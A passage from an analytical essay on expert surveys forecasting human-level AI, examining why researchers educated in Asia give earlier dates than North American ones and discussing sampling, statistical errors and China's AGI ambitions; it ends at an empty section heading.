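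Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group and not a survey sample, made the November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone concerns a single profession, while HLMI also requires AI to wire houses and perform surgery, so someone could consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and HLMI in 2047.

Whether that is a sensible combination depends on how much faster progress becomes once AI does the research. Lifland and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI were more doubtful. Their median estimate was an even chance that the argument for such an explosion is broadly correct. They gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. The two groups' dates may therefore differ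 because they disagree about how much AI will speed up research, as well as about how capable AI already is.

A small group can respond to news much faster than a large survey. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in about three months Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. ESPAI's organisers took more than a year to publish their 2024 results. But members of a small group who discuss the same evidence are likely to share their mistakes, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among people working separately.

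### Staff of AI companies

Conference authors mostly judge AI by the systems they can use, while staff at the leading companies also see unreleased models. ESPAI reaches some of these staff, but only if they publish at one of the six venues, and people in industry were less likely to reply. The "industry" category also includes many researchers who have never seen an unreleased frontier model. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because companies are doing a growing share of AI research and have reasons to keep it secret.

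The evidence behind the 2027 forecast shows how much insiders' knowledge can matter. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The estimate, which is for scores on a combined set of tests, has a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this. Academic researchers can't check that conclusion, and those who answered ESPAI in 2023 or 2024 didn't know about it.

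Insiders' dates are not necessarily the most accurate. Insiders have financial and personal reasons to believe in their companies' prospects, and people who expect AI to progress quickly are probably more likely to join. A useful survey would ask conference authors and staff at several leading companies the same HLMI question at the same time. It could also ask the staff whether they had used unreleased models, to help separate the effect of inside knowledge from the effect of working for an AI company.

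### Researchers who publish in Asian languages

ESPAI includes many researchers from Asia. Of the 1,609 people in the 2023 regional comparison for HLMI, 624 earned their first degree in Asia, more than in any other region. But all of them had published at English-language international venues. The sampling frame excludes researchers who publish mainly in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, including many engineers who apply AI in local industries.

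The London survey's questionnaire was available only in English, and the team drew its list of people to invite from English-language papers. Only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom. In some countries, the ESPAI organisers could offer only a donation to charity, which may have encouraged fewer people to respond than a direct payment would have.

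Reweighting the answers can't correct for people who were never invited to respond. Giving more weight to the Asian-educated researchers who replied, as in the calculation above, assumes that they represent colleagues who publish only at home. But Asian researchers who study abroad or publish at NeurIPS read much of the same work as their American colleagues, so their views may be closer to American views than those of the researchers the surveys miss.

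### People outside machine learning

Both ESPAI milestones, HLMI and FAOL, cover all human work, most of which machine-learning researchers have never done. They know what current systems can learn, but a surgeon knows better what can go wrong in an operation, and an electrician knows why wiring an old house is harder than wiring a new one. None of the six ESPAI venues specialises in robotics, although both milestones include physical work. Several of the safety leaders said they expected robots to be the limiting factor, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

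Surveys that include people outside the field have given very different dates for AGI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess was 2032, with 90% confidence that AGI would arrive by 2040. A best guess may mean the single most likely year, which is often earlier than the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. LEAP's broader panel of experts gave a much later median of 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. Adding more outsiders to a survey could therefore make its date earlier or later, depending on whom the organisers chose.

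## How far apart are Asian and Western researchers?

In the 2016 ESPAI, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, by 2046. Researchers who had studied in North America gave it the same chance of arriving within 74 years, by 2090. The published differences from the 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys are in the same direction but smaller. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

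The regions have converged less than the fall from 44 years to 11 suggests, because the 2016 figure compares Asia only with North America, while the 2023 figure compares it with the rest of the world.

### The 2016 result

Grace and colleagues published numbers for some groups and only a curve on a chart for others, which the table marks with a dash.

| Place of first degree | Respondents | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI | Year |
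|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 68 | 30 years | 2046 |
| China | 36 | 28 years | 2044 |
| India | 20 | – | – |
| Europe | 58 | – | – |
| France | 16 | – | – |
| North America | 64 | 74 years | 2090 |
| United States | 53 | 76 years | 2092 |
| Other regions | 21 | – | – |
| Everyone | 259 answers before cleaning | 45 years | 2061 |

Each wait comes from the group's averaged curve, as in the survey's main result.

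China and India supplied 56 of the 68 people in the Asian group. Only 12 came from the rest of the continent, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about Japan, South Korea or Singapore. The early date doesn't seem to be limited to China, though. If the groups' curves are roughly exponential, the Asian respondents who had studied outside China must have predicted a combined wait of 32 or 33 years for the whole group's wait to be 30.

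Grace and colleagues checked whether something other than region explained the gap by running a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others steady. They related the logarithm of each person's predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI to region, gender, citations, years since starting a PhD, and form of question (set years or set probabilities). People who had studied in North America predicted a wait about 2.9 times as long as otherwise similar people who had studied in Asia (95% range 1.9 to 4.3). If region made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 surveys. Gender, citations and seniority had no significant effect.

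People who had studied in Europe expected a wait about 1.7 times as long as the Asian group did, with a range from 1.1 to 2.6. Multiplying the Asian group's 30 years by 1.7 gives a rough estimate of 50 years for the European group, whose date is missing. For North America, the regression gives a somewhat larger ratio than the group dates do (2.9 against 2.5), and correcting for this lowers the European estimate to about 47 years. A wait of 47 to 50 years would put the European date between 2063 and 2066, close to the date for the whole sample.

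In the 2016 survey, North American researchers expected HLMI roughly 25 years later than European ones, a gap about as large as the one between Europeans and Asians. Describing the result as a split between Asia and the West is therefore misleading. Respondents from the Middle East gave waits about a fifth shorter than the Asian group's, but there were too few of them for this to mean much.

### How much the groups overlap

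Many Asian and North American researchers agreed with each other despite the 44-year gap between the two groups' forecasts. The regression's margins of error imply that individual answers varied enormously within each region. If we picked one person from each group at random, the North American would give the earlier date roughly one time in four. Where a researcher studied is therefore a poor guide to their forecast.

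The difference also looks smaller in probabilities than in years. Suppose each group's curve is exponential, with a median of 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America:

| Years from 2016 | Asia | North America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 9% | 12 points |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 50 | 69% | 37% | 32 points |
| 74 | 82% | 50% | 32 points |

The Asian group gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, while the North American group gives it a 25% chance. The North American estimate rises so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until 2090, 44 years after the Asian estimate.

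Researchers don't seem to think they disagree very much about when HLMI will exist. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much their view on this differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% answered "a lot", while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much".

### Who counts as Asian

The regional labels are based on where respondents studied, not on residence or nationality. For the 2016 survey, the organisers searched academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to find where respondents had been undergraduates, and used this as a proxy for country of origin. They warn that many of the Asian respondents had since moved away to study or work.

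In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 39% of respondents had taken a first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had also studied there, more than two thirds of the Asian-educated group must have been working on another continent. The reverse was true of North America, where 27% of respondents had studied and 54% worked.

The phrase "Asian researchers expect HLMI sooner" is easy to misread, because "Asian" refers to where the researchers studied. Most of them may work at the same universities and companies as the North Americans they disagree with. Zhang and colleagues recorded both where people worked and where they had studied, but included only place of study in their regression on HLMI dates. We can't tell from the published results whether a Chinese graduate working in Beijing expects HLMI earlier or later than one working in Boston.

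Place of study is also an imperfect guide to origin. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave the wrong nationality or region for up to 20% of people. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, because they put some people with typically North American views in the Asian group and vice versa. If a fifth of each group belonged in the other, a true gap of 25 percentage points in average probability would appear as 15.

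ESPAI and the 2019 survey also leave out researchers who publish mainly in Asian languages. Surveying them in Chinese, Japanese or Korean could give quite different dates.

### Regional differences on particular jobs

The 2016 paper also breaks down by region the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) and for four individual jobs. These are the waits for a 50% chance, in years from 2016:

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America | North American wait divided by Asian wait |
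|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | – | 74 | 2.5 |
| FAOL | 104 | 131 | 169 | 1.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 | 1.1 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 | 1.0 |

The Asian group gave an earlier date than the North American group every time, but the gap varied widely. Their estimates for truck driving were less than six months apart, while for retail sales the North American group expected a wait twice as long as the Asian group did.

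Europeans gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons but by far the earliest for AI researchers, nearly 30 years ahead of the Asian group. Asian-educated researchers therefore didn't expect everything sooner. But the European result may be due to chance, because the groups were small. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so if the regions were represented as in the full sample, each regional figure comes from about 25 to 30 people. Two or three unusual answers could then shift a distant date by decades.

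Wording had an even larger effect than region. Among people who had studied in Asia, asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) made the forecast 74 years later. North American forecasts were later than Asian ones by 44 years for HLMI and 64 years for FAOL. Asian respondents put FAOL in 2120, 30 years after the North American date for HLMI, so a newspaper that compared those two dates could report that Asian researchers are more doubtful about human-level AI than North Americans.

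### Does the gap appear in later surveys?

The 2019 survey only weakly supports the 2016 finding. Zhang and colleagues report that people who had studied in Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than people who had studied in North America, but this overstates the result. The regression uses logarithms, so its coefficients need converting before they can be read as percentages. The coefficient for Asia is −0.472 in the analysis of personal characteristics, which converts to a 38% shorter wait (e^(−0.472) ≈ 0.62). In a fuller analysis it is −0.495, or 39% shorter. The published 49% appears to be that second coefficient read directly as a percentage. The same mistake would explain the paper's figure of 57% for how much asking for years instead of probabilities shortened forecasts, since that coefficient is −0.570, which converts to 43%.

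The evidence for any regional difference in 2019 is also shaky. The 95% range runs from about 2% to 60% shorter. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the effect is statistically significant in the fuller analysis. Zhang and colleagues add that none of the effects in these regressions would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing many factors at once, which guards against mistaking a chance result for a real one. They ask anyone who cites the findings to mention this.

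The Asian group's wait was 38% shorter in 2019, so the North American wait was 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.9 times in the 2016 regression. The gap may not have changed between the two surveys, because the 2019 ratio could plausibly be as high as 2.5 and the 2016 ratio as low as 1.9. The milestone was also easier in 2019, at 90% of economically relevant tasks. If the regions disagree mostly about the hardest tasks, an easier milestone would bring them closer together.

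Too few of the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted from the 2016 survey were Asian researchers to show whether Asian views had changed. Only 14% of those who replied to the second invitation had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. At that rate, about seven of the 49 were from the Asian group. The later date that the 49 gave in 2019 therefore mostly reflects the views of researchers from other regions.

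The gap appeared again in 2022. Grace and colleagues state that in all three rounds up to 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America, but they don't give the size of the gap for 2022. The original AI Impacts article on the 2022 round has no regional results, but it links to the anonymised answers.

The 2023 round has by far the largest regional samples, with 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Grace and colleagues give the 11-year difference between the Asian group and everyone else, but not the forecast date for either group. AI Impacts discussed regional differences again in October 2025, but gave no figures for the 2024 round.

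### How much the gap has narrowed

The paper doesn't give the 2016 gap between Asia and everyone else, which we need for a comparison with 2023, but we estimate from the published figures that it was about 25 years. The wait for the whole sample was 45 years, and about 32% of the people whose region was known had studied in Asia. If the curves were roughly exponential and the Asian group's wait was 30 years, everyone else's would have been about 55 years.

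The same method gives approximate dates for the 2023 survey. The whole sample forecast human-level AI in 24 years, and 39% of the people in the regional comparison had studied in Asia. An 11-year gap between the groups then implies a forecast of about 18 years (2041) for the Asian group and 29 years (2052) for everyone else.

| Comparison | Asia | Others | Gap | Others' wait divided by Asian wait |
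|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Asia and North America (published) | 30 years | 74 years | 44 years | 2.5 |
| 2016, Asia and everyone else (estimated) | 30 years | 55 years | 25 years | 1.8 |
| 2023, Asia and everyone else (gap published, waits estimated) | 18 years | 29 years | 11 years | 1.6 |

Most of the drop from 44 years to 11 doesn't reflect closer agreement between the regions. Nineteen of the 33 years come from comparing Asia with the rest of the world instead of with North America. Much of the remainder comes from everybody expecting HLMI sooner, because the same ratio between shorter waits gives a smaller gap in years. If the ratio between the groups' waits had stayed at 1.8, the gap in 2023 would have been only about 14 years. The ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.6, a change small enough that sampling error in 2016 or the assumption of exponential curves could explain it.

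A persistent ratio is better evidence of a real regional difference than any single gap in years. The 2016 groups were small, and surprising results from small surveys often fail to replicate, but this one appeared again in the much larger 2023 sample. However, a difference of 11 years is modest compared with the 17 years between the two forms of the HLMI question in the same round.

In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia also gave higher chances than those who had studied in North America to both extremely good outcomes from HLMI and human extinction from AI. The median chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be extremely good was 15% for the Asian group and 10% for the North American group. Both groups gave a median 5% chance to an extremely bad effect. On separate questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, the Asian median was 10%, compared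 with 5% for both North America and Europe.

### "2050 to 2060" in the West and "15 to 20 years" in Asia

In the 2016 data, Asian respondents expected human-level AI in 30 years, and even the Chinese group gave 28. The North American date was 2090, and the estimate for everyone outside the Asian group was about 2071. These figures contradict both parts of a summary people sometimes give, that Western experts expect human-level AI between 2050 and 2060 while Asian experts expect it in 15 to 20 years. The date near 2060 is the estimate for all respondents together, including those who had studied in Asia.

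The figure of 15 to 20 years does not appear in the regional results of the papers on the 2016 and 2023 rounds or of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Anyone who cites it should name the survey and year it comes from and the definition of human-level AI that the survey used.

Two innocent explanations are possible, though both are guesses. Somebody may have counted the years from 2026 to the Asian date of 2046, which gives 20. Or the figure may come from more recent answers. In the 2023 round, the estimated Asian wait is 18 years, which gives 2041, and the estimated date for everyone else is 2052, so the slogan fits that round fairly well. If the figure came from there, the difference behind it is 11 years, not several decades.

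The slogan has another fault, which is that it gives a calendar date for one group and a number of years for the other. A calendar date stays put as a survey ages, but "15 to 20 years" moves forward every time somebody repeats it:

| Year in which someone repeats the claim | What "15 to 20 years" means | Distance from "2050 to 2060" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2031 to 2036 | 14 to 29 years |
| 2023 | 2038 to 2043 | 7 to 22 years |
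| 2026 | 2041 to 2046 | 4 to 19 years |
| 2035 | 2050 to 2055 | The ranges overlap |

By 2035 the regions would appear to agree, without any researcher changing their mind. Accurate figures can mislead in the same way. A reader who finds "30 years" in the 2016 paper today might take it to mean 2056, ten years later than the respondents meant. Converting every wait to a calendar year and giving the survey year avoids the problem.

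### How the mix of regions changes the overall date

Because the regions disagree, a survey's overall date depends partly on how many people from each region answer. Take a survey with only two groups, whose curves are exponential with the 2016 medians of 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America. If w is the share of Asian-educated respondents, the average probability after t years is

A(t) = w · (1 − 2^(−t/30)) + (1 − w) · (1 − 2^(−t/74))

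and the overall date is the t at which this reaches 50%.

| Asian share | Wait for a 50% chance | Year, counting from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74 years | 2090 |
| 25% | 58 years | 2074 |
| 50% | 46 years | 2062 |
| 75% | 37 years | 2053 |
| 100% | 30 years | 2046 |

Raising the Asian share of respondents from 25% to 50% brings the forecast date forward by 12 years, even if nobody in either group changes their answer. That is nearly as large as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI.

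The mix of regions changed far too little between 2016 and 2023 to explain why forecasts became so much earlier. Among people whose region was known, the Asian share rose from about 32% to 39%. If both groups had kept their 2016 forecasts, a wait of 30 years for Asia and 55 for everyone else, that increase would have shortened the overall forecast wait by about two years. It fell by 21 years, from 45 to 24. Lower response rates among people who had studied in Asia have a similarly small effect on the overall forecast.

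The overall date has also become less sensitive to the share of respondents educated in Asia. If we compare Asia with everyone else, raising that share from 25% to 50% would have moved the 2016 date by about seven years. With the waits estimated for 2023, the same change would move the date by only three years, from about 2049 to 2046. This assumes that the new respondents would resemble the Asian-educated researchers who already answer.

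## What could explain the regional difference?

In every ESPAI round up to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America. Nobody has shown why. Seniority and citations explain little of the gap, and chance is unlikely to produce it in every round. People educated in different places may really hold different expectations about AI, but the gap could also come from who leaves Asia to work in the field, or from how people read and answer a questionnaire in English.

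### Government plans, public optimism and research culture

The timing makes government plans an unlikely explanation. The first ESPAI round, which already showed the gap, ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. China's State Council set its goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030 a year later, and the Politburo called for the development of AGI only in spring 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about China's ambitions in early 2025. If these announcements had persuaded researchers that HLMI was near, the gap should have widened after 2017, but measured as a ratio between waits, it stayed about the same or shrank a little. Chinese plans also couldn't explain why Asian respondents who had studied outside China, most of them in India, gave a wait only a few years longer than the Chinese group's.

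DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which might have mattered more. Go has far more players in East Asia than anywhere else, so the win could have made HLMI seem closer to people who grew up with the game. But the effect should have faded by 2023, and it should have been weak among Indian graduates from the start.

A more popular explanation is that optimism about AI is more widespread in Asia. In Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and only 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), 77% of the people surveyed in China thought that AI at or above human level should be developed. Americans seem warier. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues,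 2025), 41% of American adults agreed that developers should never choose to build AI that has experiences of its own, and 31% disagreed. These questions are too different for a direct comparison, and working in AI may matter as much as nationality, since only 17% of the AI researchers in the same study wanted developers never to build AI that has experiences.

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* gives several reasons for Chinese optimism. Censors remove posts about self-driving car crashes, there are no independent unions to campaign against automation, and some parents trust the government to keep harmful products away from their children. Many scholars, investors and entrepreneurs said that China's rapid modernisation had given people faith in technology.

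Optimism about AI does not seem to explain the difference, since someone can think AI will be good for humanity and also think it will take a century. In one of the regressions on their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues included each respondent's view of how good or bad human-level AI would be. That view had almost no relationship with the predicted date, and the difference between Asia and North America, though statistically uncertain, was about the same size as in the regression without it. Asian-educated respondents to the 2023 ESPAI also gave a higher median chance of human extinction than Western ones did, which is hard to reconcile with their being more optimistic in general.

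Experience of rapid modernisation is the most plausible cultural explanation, because it directly concerns the speed of change. A person who watched a poor city become rich in twenty years might reasonably expect other large changes to come quickly. But the people interviewed were explaining their confidence in technology, not their forecasts for HLMI, so the link to forecast dates is a guess.

### What a survey inside China found

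If Chinese research culture leads researchers to predict early dates, researchers who live in China should predict them too. Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires in China between May and July 2021 and concluded that their respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad did. This would count against the cultural explanation.

This conclusion rests on a faulty comparison. Zeng and Sun found that 89% of respondents chose some date for strong AI, including the option "after 2120". They compared this with Toby Walsh's survey, in which AI researchers gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2109. But the 89% is not a probability that strong AI will exist by 2120, because it counts everyone who gave a date, whatever the date was. It would have been the same if all of them had chosen 2030.

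The other results are mixed. The most popular answer was 2050, close to the 2044 that Chinese-educated researchers gave in the 2016 ESPAI, and the second most popular was "after 2120". More people expected strong AI after 2050 than before it. The definition of strong AI was also stricter than that of HLMI in one respect, since it required human-level intelligence "in all aspects", and some doubters objected that machines could never have consciousness or emotions.

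The sample is also a problem, because the organisers released the questionnaire publicly and shared it through the messaging app WeChat, so they had little control over who answered. Only 29% of the respondents, about 300 people, were AI scholars or developers. The survey is a good reason not to assume that everyone in China expects human-level AI soon, but it can't show whether Chinese AI researchers differ from American ones.

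### Seniority, employer and subfield

The regional gap might come from some other difference between the groups. For example, if the Asian-educated respondents tended to be younger, and younger researchers expected HLMI sooner, the Asian-educated group would give earlier forecasts even if region had no effect.

Differences in seniority are unlikely to explain the regional gap in the 2016 results, because the regression by Grace and colleagues already allowed for seniority and citations. One full unit on the seniority scale, which is a large difference in experience, went with a predicted wait for human-level AI about 10% longer, or about 40% longer at the top of the 95% range. Even the higher figure is much smaller than the regional gap, since the waits North American researchers predicted were almost three times as long as those Asian researchers predicted.

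That regression left out employers. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. Zhang and colleagues included the type of workplace in 2019. Academics predicted waits about 19% longer than other respondents did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if every respondent educated in Asia had worked in industry and every one educated in North America had worked in a university, a 19% difference would account for only about a third of the regional gap in that survey.

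Differences in subfield might explain part of the regional gap, but nobody has tested this properly. Researchers who worked in computer vision from 2012 to 2016, when it was progressing quickly, might have expected HLMI sooner than those who worked on robots. If Asian universities trained more vision researchers, this would create a regional gap. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who had published at different venues gave almost the same date, which counts slightly against the idea, but each venue covers many subfields. The questionnaire asks which area of AI people have worked in longest, so the organisers could compare Asian and North American researchers within the same area.

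### Migration and selection

ESPAI groups people by where they earned their first degree, so its Asian group includes many who have since left Asia. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about 49% of the researchers were of Asian origin, but only 18% lived in Asia.

Migration should make the gap smaller if people adopt the views of those around them. In fact, the gap in 2016 was too large for the emigrants to have fully adopted North American views. If the groups' curves were roughly exponential, the Asian group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2046 and the North American group gave it 25%. Suppose that 69% of the Asian-educated respondents had moved to other continents, the lowest share consistent with where the 2019 respondents had studied and worked, and that all of them had come to agree with the North Americans. The average probability among those who had stayed in Asia, x, would then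 have to satisfy

0.69 × 25% + 0.31 × x = 50%

which gives x ≈ 106%. No probability can be that high, so at least some of the emigrants must have kept earlier expectations than their North American colleagues. This relies on the 2019 share of emigrants applying to a small sample from 2016, but it makes current surroundings a poor explanation on their own. Censorship in China, for example, could hardly account for the views of someone who has lived in California for ten years.

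The emigrants may have formed their expectations before they left, or people who expected a great deal from AI may have been more likely to leave. A student who moves from Chennai to Montreal for a doctorate in machine learning takes a large risk on the field, while a student from Montreal can enter the same programme with less conviction. Publishing at a leading conference could select people in a similar way if researchers need more determination to do it from a university with few connections to the field's main centres.

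If this kind of selection occurs, Europeans who moved to North America should also give earlier dates than Europeans who stayed. Asian researchers who never left, and who publish mainly in their own languages, should give later dates than the Asian-educated people in ESPAI. The late answers in Zeng and Sun's survey fit this second prediction, but the sample is so mixed that many other patterns would fit it too. ESPAI's organisers could easily check the prediction about Europeans, because they have already looked up respondents' education in public profiles, which usually list current jobs too.

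### Language and the meaning of "every task"

People with the same beliefs might also give different answers because they use numbers differently or understand the question differently. Many Asian-educated respondents speak English as a second or third language, and ESPAI's definition of HLMI states several conditions in a few lines.

The 2016 results don't match a general habit among Asian researchers of predicting earlier dates. Such a habit should shorten every forecast by roughly the same factor, but the gap between Asian and North American researchers ranged from almost nothing for truck driving to a factor of two and a half for HLMI.

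A habit of giving high percentages is harder to rule out. It would explain why Asian-educated respondents in 2023 gave higher chances both to extremely good outcomes and to extinction. It would also produce earlier dates among people who estimated the chance of HLMI by set years, since a higher percentage implies an earlier date. Among people who named the number of years until a 50% chance, a general tendency to give high numbers would produce later dates. The organisers could therefore test this with answers they already have by calculating the regional gap separately for each form of the question. The published regression adjusts for the form of the question but doesn't show whether the gap differs between the two forms.

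The groups may also have read "every task" differently. In 2016, Asian-educated respondents predicted that machines would take 3.5 times as long to do every occupation as to do every task, compared with 2.3 times as long among North Americans. We would expect this if more of the Asian group took "every task" to mean ordinary tasks, and thought about the hardest cases only when asked about whole occupations.

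The 2019 question left less room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of 90% and told respondents to count the tasks in O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. The estimated gap was smaller than in 2016 but didn't disappear, so a loose reading of "every" may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. Both pieces of evidence are weak, because the 2016 figures for full automation of labor (FAOL) come from very small regional groups and the 2019 estimate has a wide margin of error.

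### Chance

Chance is very unlikely to explain why the difference between Asia and North America went in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the samples are not completely independent because some people probably answered more than one round. Small groups often produce large differences by accident, particularly when researchers compare many groups at once. The 2016 regression tested eight factors, but the difference was so large relative to its margin of error that it would remain highly significant after a correction for all eight.

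Chance may have exaggerated the original 44-year gap. A difference between subgroups attracts the most attention when chance has made it look larger than it is, so repeat surveys tend to find a smaller one. The 2023 result is therefore a better guide to the size of the gap, even though it compares Asia with everyone else.

### Are Asian researchers better informed?

One interpretation of the gap is that Asian-educated researchers anticipated AI progress better than their peers. In 2016 they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, while the sample as a whole gave it the same chance by 2061. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the whole sample's date was 2047, close to the Asian-educated researchers' 2016 forecast.

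But other people's agreement doesn't make a forecast correct, and there is no HLMI outcome to check yet. The Asian group's date also moved about five years earlier by 2023, according to the estimate in the previous section, so recent progress surprised them too. When progress is fast, people who gave early dates look well informed whether or not they had good reasons. Nothing in the surveys suggests that the Asian group knew more, since neither citations nor experience was associated with earlier dates.

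### Are Western researchers more cautious?

If "cautious" means reluctant to predict rapid progress, it describes the North American group fairly well. It describes Europeans less well, because their 2016 forecasts for HLMI were roughly midway between the Asian and North American ones. Grouping both as "the West" hides a difference about half as large as the one between Asia and North America. The label "Asia" is also too broad, since in 2016 it mostly meant China and India.

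The word "cautious" may also mislead readers about which group worries more about the dangers of AI, since the evidence suggests that Asian researchers do. The Asian-educated group gave the higher median chance of extinction in 2023. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% of respondents thought that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, as did 72% of those who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies. A late date isn't a careful assumption for planning either, because someone who prepares for dangerous AI in 2090 will be poorly prepared if it arrives in 2046.

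Chinese institutions show caution too. ChinaTalk recounts that Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers warn about. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that some readers take this as the journal's own view and that the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for a slowdown. Still, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, a calmer view than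 many American researchers hold.

### Is China racing toward AGI?

Early dates from Chinese-educated researchers may look like a sign that China is racing toward AGI, and much American policy depends on whether it is. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument in AI safety discussions that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* notes that the administration also cites a race to explain its push for more energy production.

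There is evidence that China has ambitions to build AGI. *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on Chinese scientific papers and reports that many credible scholars take AGI seriously and work under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage". The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Xi Jinping's speeches implied AGI ambitions years ago, without using the term. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI the company's destination. Alibaba announced in early 2025 that it would spend about $52 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and named AGI as its ultimate goal.

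ChinaTalk nevertheless judges that the sceptic in its debate has the stronger case, especially on government policy. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and an article in the *People's Daily* explained the Politburo's 2023 statement in roughly that sense. The industry ministry listed the field as a funding priority alongside the metaverse, and asked for data centres with just 1,024 specialised AI chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

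Some of this evidence is now out of date. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI and mentions general-purpose models separately, so the milder translation no longer fits. Qian concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is near and decisive. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and officials who support AI-powered robots are probably thinking of the shrinking workforce. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, because of the government's priorities and limits on the industry.

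Company leaders are bolder than officials, but they don't agree on what they are building. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, the scientist Zhu Song-Chun complains that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money. *What is AGI* adds that companies often have no shared definition of it. Alibaba's chief executive has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, a much lower bar than performing every task. Many leading Chinese scientists think AGI must learn by acting in the physical world through a robot body. Qian expects this route to be much slower than the one American laboratories favour, in which AI writes the code for better AI.

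The regional pattern in public statements is nearly the reverse of the one in the surveys. American executives have talked about automating AI research within months or a few years, while many Chinese scientists describe a longer timeline. This may be changing. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Qian also points out that Chinese companies automate their own programming without calling it a step toward AGI. MiniMax, for example, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code.

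ESPAI can't show what China is doing. The 2016 date for China came from 36 people who had studied there, many of whom had probably left. They were asked what will be possible, not what their government wants or will pay for. A researcher who expects HLMI soon may want the state to speed up, slow down or stay out. Governments also act for reasons that have little to do with researchers' dates, such as growth, military power and employment, and they face practical limits however enthusiastic they are. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu of Tencent says one of the key uncertainties is whether China can make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

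The American results show that researchers' dates can be a very poor guide to how much a country will invest in AGI. In 2016, researchers who had studied in the United States gave 2092, the latest date of any country with a published figure. Yet American companies later made by far the largest investments in AGI. By early 2025, OpenAI was worth about $300 billion, while none of the main Chinese start-ups with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion.

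### A study that could separate the explanations

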